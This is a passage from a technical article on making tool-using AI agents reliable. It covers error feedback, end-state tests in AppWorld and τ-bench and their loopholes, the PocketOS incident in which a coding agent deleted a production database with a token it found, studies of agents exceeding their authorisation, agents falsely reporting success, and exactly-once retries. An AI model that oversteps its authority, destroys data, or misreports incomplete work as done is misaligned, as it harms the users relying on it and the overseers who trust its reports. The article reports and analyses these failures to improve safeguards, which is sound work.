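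*ReliabilityBench* (2026) injects faults into tools for jobs such as scheduling and travel booking. It found that simpler agents did better than complex ones under stress, so elaborate recovery mechanisms evidently don't guarantee recovery.

### What an error message should contain

A model that receives an error has roughly three choices, which *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) matches to kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct it after an invalid argument, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of permission. Some errors, such as a missing file, don't point to any single response.

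Models often choose the wrong next step when given only the error message. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors. Five of them retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried.

They then added a sentence stating what to do, and varied where it appeared. One version kept the failed call in the history and put a note about it in a new user message. This version raised success on ToolMaze's open errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. When they deleted the failed call instead, Llama models had severe trouble stopping when they should. No version was best for every model, and the note did not measurably improve results on a second benchmark of 24 tasks.

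The software that added the note had to infer the type of error from its wording. A program with access to the exact type did better still. The tool is often the best source of this information, and its developer should include it in the feedback, though few seem to do so. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which the error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberate failures but never gave a cause or a fix.

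Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of SWE-agent's message during development. Without the type of error, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected text, it repeated the same edit more often. They don't give figures for these effects, but the parts of their message carry over well to other tools:

| Part | Failed edit | Failed booking |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | `format_html` is undefined | The Miramar is full on 14 March |
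| What the agent tried | The rejected lines | The hotel, night and guest in the request |
| Effect on the state | The file is unchanged | No booking exists |
| Relevant current state | The original lines | Rooms are free on 13 and 15 March |
| Next step | Correct the edit before trying again | Ask the guest about another night |

Other experiments support naming the options in feedback. In one cited by Woo and colleagues, listing the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) applied a similar idea to silent faults on 80 of ToolMaze's harder workflows. When a monitor added a note to the tool's result, naming the violated condition and the tools available for recovery, average success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

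But more detail doesn't always help. Woo and colleagues also cite a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw error messages worked about as well as explanations based on the database's structure. The agents mainly needed to detect the failure and try again. Database errors often name the faulty part of the query, so there may have been little left to explain.

The line about the action's effect on the state needs the most care, because the model will rely on it when deciding whether to retry. SWE-agent can reliably report that the file is unchanged because it has just restored it. A booking tool can reliably report that no booking exists if the hotel has refused the request. After a timeout, the booking may or may not exist, so the message should state that the outcome is unknown and give the model a way to look up the booking.

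## AppWorld: testing the end state and unintended changes

An agent can receive accurate feedback after every call and still do the wrong thing, such as asking the wrong friend for money. To catch this, a test has to compare the final state with what the user wanted. The AppWorld benchmark (Trivedi et al., 2024) does this for tasks in simulated everyday apps.

*ProST* (2025) lists the nine apps, which are simplified versions of services such as Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. According to *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, the apps offer 457 functions and hold data on about 100 fictional people. The agent writes programs that call these functions. There are 750 tasks, which take about ten calls each on average.

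AppWorld's tests compare the databases before and after the run. The benchmark comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes these tests as a way to confirm that the agent completed the task and to detect unintended changes. The first check is a postcondition for the whole task, and the second enforces a frame condition, which requires everything outside the task to stay as it was. Neither check depends on the order of the agent's calls, so different programs can pass.

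### Requesting payment for a dinner

In one task, the agent must send a Venmo payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes what its tests check:

1. The agent's final answer is correct.
2. Only the expected database tables changed.
3. The agent neither edited nor deleted any existing payment request.
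4. The new requests match the expected shares.

The fourth test checks for the required change, and the second and third check for unintended ones. Suppose Ana owes $20, Ben $25 and Chloe $30 (the names and amounts are invented). An agent that forgets Ben or asks him for $52 fails the fourth test. It fails the third if it also deletes an old request, and the second if it deletes a playlist.

But an agent that sends Chloe's request twice passes all four. The fourth test puts the new requests into a dictionary, a data structure that stores one value for each key, and uses the receiver as the key:

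```
Requests sent:  Ana 20, Ben 25, Chloe 30, Chloe 30
Dictionary:     {Ana: 20, Ben: 25, Chloe: 30}
Expected:       {Ana: 20, Ben: 25, Chloe: 30}
```

The second request to Chloe overwrites the first in the dictionary, so the comparison succeeds. The table test also misses the error, because the task is supposed to add payment requests. A test that checks for exactly one new request per debtor would catch it.

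Abrich found this gap by altering correct runs of 48 tasks, built from 16 templates. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Repeating the last write added data in five templates, and the tests missed the duplicate in two of them. In the second of these, the agent added the same song to a queue twice. Tests that checked the count in both templates rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. One older agent run had started playing music without being asked, and it passed both the original and the repaired tests.

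These figures don't measure how often AppWorld passes a bad run, because Abrich read the tests before choosing what to alter. But agents do repeat the payment call on their own. Of 249 baseline runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 made an identical call twice and six left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed at least one test, so AppWorld didn't wrongly pass any of them.

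A gap in the tests can matter more when developers train a model by rewarding it for passing them. Three published training methods appear to use the dinner task, and all three would give the duplicate the same reward as a correct run.

Abrich also audited WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, and found that evidence of an unintended change can disappear before the test runs. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent edits a form field that isn't part of the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich checked each run only once, after submission, the test passed all 36 valid runs that included an unrequested edit. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem in a later experiment.

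### Comparing the whole database

τ-bench is the 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench, which supplied the airline and shop tasks in SOTERIA's tests. Its developer, the customer-service software company Sierra, took a simpler approach to unintended changes. For each task, the benchmark's authors specify the final database that a correct agent would produce, and the test requires an exact match. An extra payment request would fail without a special count test, as would any other extra record. For some tasks, the agent's messages must also contain certain information, such as a price.

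An exact match works only if a task has a single correct outcome. If either of two flights would satisfy the customer, the test will reject one of them. The comparison must also leave out values that legitimately vary, such as the time of a booking. τ-bench avoids much of this trouble by giving the simulated customer detailed instructions meant to leave one valid solution.

Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), allows more kinds of test. It adds telephone support, where the customer can also use tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Each problem comes with three sets of functions. One creates the fault, one repairs it, and one tests a condition such as "the phone is connected". The benchmark's software confirms that the task passes only after all the repairs have been made.

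Telephone tasks use only these conditions, not a database match, so they protect less against unintended effects. An agent that restored the connection but also switched on roaming, which the customer didn't need, could pass if no condition checked roaming.

τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

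C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts, for example, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is 0.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass^4 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass^4 of about 6%. An airline would probably prefer the first agent, because the airline could learn which requests to send to a person.

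### Scores and errors in the tests

The early AppWorld score in the table below comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*. The recent one is the best result in Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, which covers one of the benchmark's two test sets. The recent airline score is the highest from the continuous runs in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, and the telephone score is the highest in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on all three of the older τ-bench subjects. The recent banking score is the highest that Artificial Analysis lists.

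| Tasks | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT-4o: 27% (2024) | 91% (March 2026) |
| Airline | GPT-4o: 35% (2024) | GPT-5.1: 80% (November 2026) |
| Shop | GPT-4o: 61% (2024) | Above 80% |
| Telephone support | GPT-4.1: 34% (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6: 99% |
| Banking | Best model at launch: 25.5% (2026) | Qwen3.8 Max: 51% |

The rows mix different agents and versions of the tasks, so they show only the general trend. In banking, a newer domain, the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. Consistency is still poor there. In Sierra's own tests, GPT-5.5 had a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%.

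Errors in the tests make the older scores hard to interpret. *Benchmark*, a Princeton page, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so a perfect score could require wrong behaviour. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found that mistakes by the simulated customers prevented success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telephone ones.

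*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) documents a τ²-bench run that was marked as a failure because of the answer key. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the test failed it because the reply did not contain "1628". Tests can also pass runs that should fail. An audit cited by Abrich found that τ-bench passes empty responses on some tasks. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request, because doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state.

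Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections to the airline, shop and telephone tasks.

### Agents that wrongly report success

A reliable end-state test lets researchers check whether an agent's own report is true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent falsely claimed success at the end, for example by reporting a refund it never issued.

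The share of failures that were false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. By subject, it was 45% for airlines, 47% for shops and only 3% for telephone support. Advani suggests that customers who can check their own phones may prevent false claims, though telephone support also differs from the other subjects in other ways.

Advani identified claims of success by searching each closing message for phrases such as "successfully". Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. τ²-bench's verdicts determine which runs count as failures, so an error in its answer key could cause a truthful report to be labelled a "false success".

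In AppWorld, agents end a task by recording a status of "success" or "fail", so there is no need to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These runs used models from 2024 or earlier, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish. In many of the runs falsely recorded as successes, the agent had only looked up information and had not changed anything in any app. An action layer could catch such cases without understanding the task, because a request to change something can't be complete if no write has run.

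Newer models also make false claims, particularly in misleading environments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites deliberately altered to cause trouble. Four of the six text-based agents declared at least 99% of these runs complete, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% complete, but more than half of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success response. It finished without checking the order, which would have shown that the return had not gone through.

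A report can also be wrong because the agent checked only part of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had sent the changes to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so it hadn't delivered them as requested. Of the unfaithful claims in that study, 69% overstated success.

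*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may encourage such claims by rewarding the appearance of completion without reliably distinguishing it from real completion. Even an accurate end-state test can leave the agent's report to the user unchecked. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), two agents tried to deliver audio clips, and the tool rejected both attempts. One agent apologised for the error, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the test checked only the final state.

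Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them. Instead, it mostly kept moving around. An action layer that can itself test whether the goal has been met could end such a run, which would save computation and prevent further unwanted changes.

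### A second model as judge

Many developers ask a second model to read the trace and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on a sample of τ²-bench runs and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification. The three judges that Advani examined more closely tended to rate confidently worded runs as successful, whatever the outcome. They rated agents that reported their failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success.

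A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms. The classifier also learned subject-specific vocabulary, so its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

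Advani's AppWorld experiment is weaker evidence against judges. The best judge scored 0.54, but the sample contained only failed runs, some with honest reports and some with false ones. A judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete would also have scored about 0.5.

Stronger judges may do better, but unintended effects still seem hard to judge. Abrich cites a study of long computer tasks in which the best judge of runs with harmful side effects, GPT-5.5, named the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 such runs.

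Code that inspects the final state has been more reliable. In another study cited by Abrich, the official tests of AppWorld, τ²-bench and ToolSandbox rejected 100 of 110 deliberately damaged end states. The ten they missed were all unintended changes in ToolSandbox. Such tests can also reject good work, and a review of 150 failure verdicts across five computer-use benchmarks found that 15.3% were wrong.

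A model judge is more useful for requirements that a database doesn't record. Microsoft uses both methods in ThinkingBox, its software for testing agents. Code checks the records and actions, while a model answers narrow questions, such as whether the reply tells a hotel guest that a room preference isn't guaranteed. This limits the harm from a bad judge, because an agent that didn't make the booking fails the code check however confident its reply sounds.

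### Without an answer key

Whoever wrote the dinner task made up the scenario, so they know who still owes money. A live action layer receives only an instruction such as "ask everyone who hasn't paid for their share", and somebody has to work out the correct end state from messages and past payments. If the same model does this and sends the payment requests, one misunderstanding can make both the action and the test wrong. Suppose Chloe paid in cash and said so in a text message that the model overlooked. The model will send her a payment request, and its own test will count that request as correct.

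The user would probably catch this mistake if the agent asked them to approve the list of names and amounts before sending anything. Code can then compare the actual changes with the approved list. EffectMatch, a system that Abrich mentions, similarly compares lasting changes with an approved outcome and blocks those that don't match.

Frame conditions are often easier to write in advance than the full answer. A developer can require that a task of this kind add at most one payment request per person and change nothing else. This rule catches the duplicate request to Chloe even if nobody has worked out who owes what. It doesn't catch the unnecessary request after she paid in cash, or a missing request to Ben.

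Live data also make these checks harder. A benchmark can reset its database, run one agent and attribute every difference to that agent. At a real hotel, other guests' bookings would make an exact match fail almost every time, so the action layer has to compare only the records that the agent could have affected. *TOBench* (2026), a benchmark with some live data, recommends running the checks soon after the task ends, before outside changes make the expected answer wrong.

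Even a perfect comparison of end states doesn't show how the agent got there. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right state but break a mandatory rule. Advani reports that the study found violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench's recorded successes. These figures are uncertain because the method relies partly on model judges.

A correct end state can also hide a duplicate action that the agent later reversed. Suppose an agent books two rooms for R. Osei, notices the mistake and cancels one. The hotel now lists one active booking, as requested, so a test of active bookings passes. But the guest has received two confirmations and may owe a cancellation fee. If the hotel keeps the cancelled record, a full database comparison might find it. Otherwise, the action layer needs the trace, which contains two calls to `book_room` and one cancellation.

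## PocketOS: a production database deleted by one API call

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records. Some reports give the wrong date, including AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which has "Friday, April 25" although 25 April was a Saturday.

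The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud host Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway published its own account a few days later, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

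### Two accounts of the deletion

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

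The agent then sent Railway a single command from the shell:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The deletion took nine seconds. The backups also disappeared from view, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

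More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later did, and Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The two accounts agree about the token and the command, but differ on other points:

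| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token permissions | Railway has no scoped tokens, so "every token is effectively root" | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account |
| Backups | They were on the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies off-site |
| Route | Railway's API, which the company encourages agents to use | A legacy endpoint that bypassed Railway's safer tools |

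Both seem partly right about the tokens. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. A staging token could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of these three types as limited to particular operations. If the domains belonged to the production site, even a project token limited to production might have been able to delete the site's database.

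Crane wrote about the backups before Railway restored the data, and cited the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the restore. Whichever it was, the dashboard showed no backups while a recoverable copy still existed, so here too the observation didn't match the actual state.

### The checks that could have helped

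| Check | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The rule that the agent later quoted concerned git commands, and no code enforced it |
| Token scope | The token gave access to the whole account |
| Proof that the volume belonged to staging | The API required only a volume ID |
| Approval | The API didn't ask for confirmation |
| Delayed deletion | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted at once |

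The quoted rule forbade destructive git commands, such as a forced push, unless the user requested them. The reason for the rule clearly applies to a request to a cloud host too, even though that isn't a git command. Crane concludes that prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

It is still worth stating an agent's scope clearly in the prompt, because this can make a large difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, that offered opportunities to do too much. Claude Code never exceeded its authorisation when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did in 17.1% of runs when only that statement was removed.

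A precondition for the deletion could have been:

```
P:  the volume belongs to staging
    the user asked to delete this volume
```

Production and staging IDs have the same form, so the action layer would have to look up the volume in Railway's records. The second condition would have failed even if the volume had belonged to staging.

Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands. An approval dialog would at least have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which might have alarmed someone. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of Crane's suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that. A message to the owner's phone would be better.

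The agent also reached Railway through `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. An action layer can check only the calls that pass through it, so a contract attached to a dedicated Railway tool would not have applied. To stop an agent from bypassing the layer this way, a developer has to keep powerful tokens out of files that the agent's shell can read, or restrict the shell's network access.

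### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what Crane called a confession, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't verified this, and had violated its instructions.

A language model generates such a reply from the text in its context, which by then included the command, the outcome and an upset user's question. It could plausibly apologize for guessing whether or not anything like a guess led to the command, so the reply is not evidence of what caused the agent's choice. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step is also an inference.

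The trace is better evidence, because it records which files the agent opened and what it sent. Finding the cause would take an experiment, such as running the same task many times with and without the token in the unrelated file. Qu and colleagues used this method when they removed the scope statement from otherwise identical prompts.

### What Railway changed

Railway's main change was to make deletions through the API wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. This makes `volumeDelete` reversible for two days. An owner who notices a mistaken deletion in that time can cancel it, regardless of why the agent requested it or how broad the agent's token was. The delay doesn't protect against deletions that bypass `volumeDelete`, such as an agent logging in to the database and deleting every row.

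Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays deleting backups as well. This addresses the failure that made PocketOS's backups seem lost and left Crane working from a three-month-old copy.

Railway had not yet fixed the token problem when it published its account. The company promised to rethink the page where users create tokens, to make it obvious what access each one gives. This could prevent people from creating an account-wide token by accident, but it wouldn't affect tokens already saved in files.

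Railway also recommends its MCP server, which existed before the deletion. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that don't need to be saved on disk. Connecting this way leaves no long-lived token for another agent to find. Abdelwahab claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent can call a permitted tool on the wrong project, and an agent with shell access can still use any existing token it finds.

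Delayed deletion can also make an API's reply harder to interpret. If the API reports success but the volume still exists, the volume may be awaiting deletion, or the request may have had no effect. The API can avoid this confusion by returning a status such as "scheduled" and the time when the deletion becomes final.

### Other accidental deletions

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traced the story to a Reddit post that its author has since removed, so the details are hard to confirm. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows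 junctions*. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer could not recover the file history.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent had written the cleanup script itself. A check on the agent's command might therefore have examined only a request to run a script. The useful precondition applies to each deletion inside the script and requires the file's real location, after following any links, to be within the test folder. Running the script in a container without access to the live files would enforce the same limit more simply.

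The error was easier to see in a case from December 2025, in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's analysis of the log. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the user's entire home directory. This explanation is more useful than the one Crane received because it identifies a logged command that anyone can inspect. A simple rule against deleting a home directory would have blocked the command.

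Even a correct command can change before it reaches the operating system. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes a cleanup command that apparently deleted a whole workspace instead of a small temporary folder. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost when one shell passed the command to another. If so, checking the command as the model wrote it would not have caught the error.

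These agents were all doing test or cleanup work, and their deletions reached beyond the intended target. Checking the action's real target, as close to the deletion as possible, would cover more of these cases than a better prompt. The PocketOS and September cases also show the danger of keeping backups where the same action can reach them. Critics on Reddit faulted the September developer for not having a remote copy.

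### Looking for an undo before allowing a call

An action layer can also ask, before a call runs, whether anything could reverse it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a guard that does this for agents with a fixed set of tools. A person first writes a table that records how each state-changing tool can be undone:

| Tier | Meaning | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the action | w |
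| T2 | The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | w × (1 − w_loss) |
| T4 | The action uses something up permanently | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the entry, and w_loss is the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches the table for a sequence of steps π that would undo it, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

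φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an action has a compensating step with *w* = 0.9. With a loss of 0.1, the step scores 0.81 and POLAR allows the action, but with a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks it. POLAR doesn't test whether the undo sequence would work.

The experiments tested six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. POLAR raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task domain. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that scored highest without POLAR did worse with it. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

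The shop results were mostly negative. The reward for gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.46 to 0.21, and POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered items. Customers often have good reason to return things, so a shop that refused all returns because they can't be undone would be of little use.

Searching for an undo sequence may not have helped even on the airline tasks. The airline table has no T1 entries, so a version of POLAR that used only T1 blocked almost every change. With one of the smaller models, that version gained 0.087 points and the full system gained 0.080. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse, so a guard that blocks everything can raise a weak agent's score. Kang, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit over blanket refusal, and that reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

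POLAR would probably have stopped the PocketOS call if the author of its table had known that deletion through the API was final. After Railway's change, the same call would fit T2 and could pass. Both are reasonable judgements about reversibility, but nobody had authorised the deletion in either case. POLAR's score doesn't measure authorisation, so an action layer needs a separate test for it.

### How often agents exceed their authority

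In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take actions their users haven't authorised. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one motivating example, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent deletes some of them. This counts as overstepping even if the user didn't need those emails.

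The sandbox deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible, and every task could be completed without them. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, making 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. (*SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark of coding agents, has a very similar figure of 19.51%.)

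The rate of a fifth may not apply to ordinary jobs, because the tasks came from known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. The rate could also be too low for these tasks, because the test counted only the unauthorised actions on each list.

Of the completed runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so finishing the job did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). No attacker misled the PocketOS agent either, so defences against planted instructions would not have helped.

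Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, effort and subject area. It doesn't prove that asking prevented unauthorised actions, because agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also replied reliably and refused requests outside the agent's authority, whereas a busy person might approve such requests.

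The harness may make up for a model that doesn't ask before continuing. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which does ask, had overstepping rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, while three more permissive coding agents had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent program. Zhang and colleagues tested three harnesses, including OpenHands, and found much smaller differences, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two studies used different tasks and setups, but permission settings could explain part of the contrast. If they do, developers should have the action layer require approval for destructive calls instead of relying on the model to ask.

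## LIMBO: acting exactly once when a reply is lost

An agent that stays within its authority can still do harm by making a correct call twice. Suppose it sends `book_room` for R. Osei and the connection times out. The request may have vanished or its reply may have gone missing, as in the earlier hotel examples, but the request may also still be on its way:

| What happened to the request | What a read-back finds now | Right response |
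|---|---|---|
| It never reached the hotel | No booking | Send it again |
| The hotel booked the room, but the reply disappeared (a lost reply) | One booking | Do nothing more |
| It is still on its way and will take effect later (a late commit) | No booking | Don't send another |

An agent can't tell from a read-back whether a request was lost or is still on its way, and it should resend only if the request was lost. Redelivery is even harder to handle because the agent sees no error. The network delivers one request twice, the hotel books two rooms, and the agent gets a reply reporting success.

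### Six services and twelve faults

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) introduces LIMBO, a benchmark that measures how agents handle lost replies. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Their rules imitate those of real providers. Billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys, but the other services don't. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and a post on one platform can take three minutes to appear in its list. Another platform has no list of posts, so the agent can't read back what it has published there.

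The tasks are ordinary office jobs, such as charging two or three customers and then emailing the finance department. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. Besides the services, the agent has a tool that waits on a simulated clock and another that asks a human operator, who answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent finishes by reporting a status and listing any operations whose outcome is uncertain.

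LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault into a chosen write, including the situations above, misleading server errors, half-finished batches and openly reported problems such as an outage. Faults that are meant to look alike produce identical replies. Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out write had happened. The agents' first actions matched in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs in which both runs had the same situation, so the agents could not tell from the reply whether the write had happened.

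The grader reads a ledger of every effect that the services committed. For each effect *j* that the task requires *n*ⱼ times, it counts *x*ⱼ, the number of times the effect occurred, and ℓⱼ, the number still in place at the end:

task completed: ℓⱼ ≥ nⱼ for every j, with no damage to unrelated records

completed exactly once: also xⱼ ≤ nⱼ for every j

If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, ℓ is 1 but *x* is 2, so the grader records a duplicate.

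Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most episodes used a simple tool-calling loop, and some used an existing agent program (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI).

### Why checking first is not enough

The natural precaution is to look for the booking and retry only if it isn't there. A late commit defeats this:

| Seconds after the timeout | Event | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent stops waiting for a reply | 0 |
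| 20 | A read-back finds no booking | 0 |
| 30 | The agent sends the request again, and the hotel books a room | 1 |
| 90 | The original request lands, and the hotel books another room | 2 |

The read-back at 20 seconds was accurate, and a read-back at 100 seconds would have found the booking. But the agent has no way of knowing that 100 seconds is long enough. Li proves that no method of checking can solve this without a limit on how late a request may arrive. The proof concerns a write that has no key and creates a new booking each time it runs. In slightly simplified form, it has four steps:

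1. Suppose the original request has vanished. A policy that always completes the task must send it again, at the latest *T* seconds after the timeout.
2. Now suppose instead that the original will land after δ seconds, where δ is greater than *T*.
3. Until δ, the hotel's records are the same in both cases, so every read-back gives the same answer. The policy therefore acts in the same way and sends the second request by time *T*.
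4. At δ the original lands too, and the guest has two bookings.

A policy that waits longer has a larger *T*, but δ can always be larger. The policy can avoid this failure only by dropping the guarantee that it completes the task whenever the request has vanished, or by getting information that a read-back doesn't provide.

One such piece of information is a guarantee that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout. If the hotel's records lag by at most λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, read back once and then decide safely. Few providers document Δ.

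Agents in LIMBO often allowed for the lag before a record appears (λ) but not for the delay before the action commits (Δ). In 123 late-commit episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and every one produced a duplicate. Almost all involved records with a documented lag. For example, an email that goes out at 90 seconds may not appear in the Sent folder until 210 seconds. An agent that waits the documented two minutes from the error checks at about 120 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

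### Why one key is enough

With an idempotency key, the agent no longer needs to know what happened to the first request. Li's second proof assumes that the service acts at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original outcome. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Every copy carries that key, including the late original and any redelivered copy, so at most one takes effect, and the acknowledgement shows that one did. In the timeline above, the retry at 30 seconds would book the room, and the original at 90 seconds would change nothing.

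Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn the two arguments into a rule for a single decision. A retry is justified if

the key guarantees that a repeat has no further effect, or

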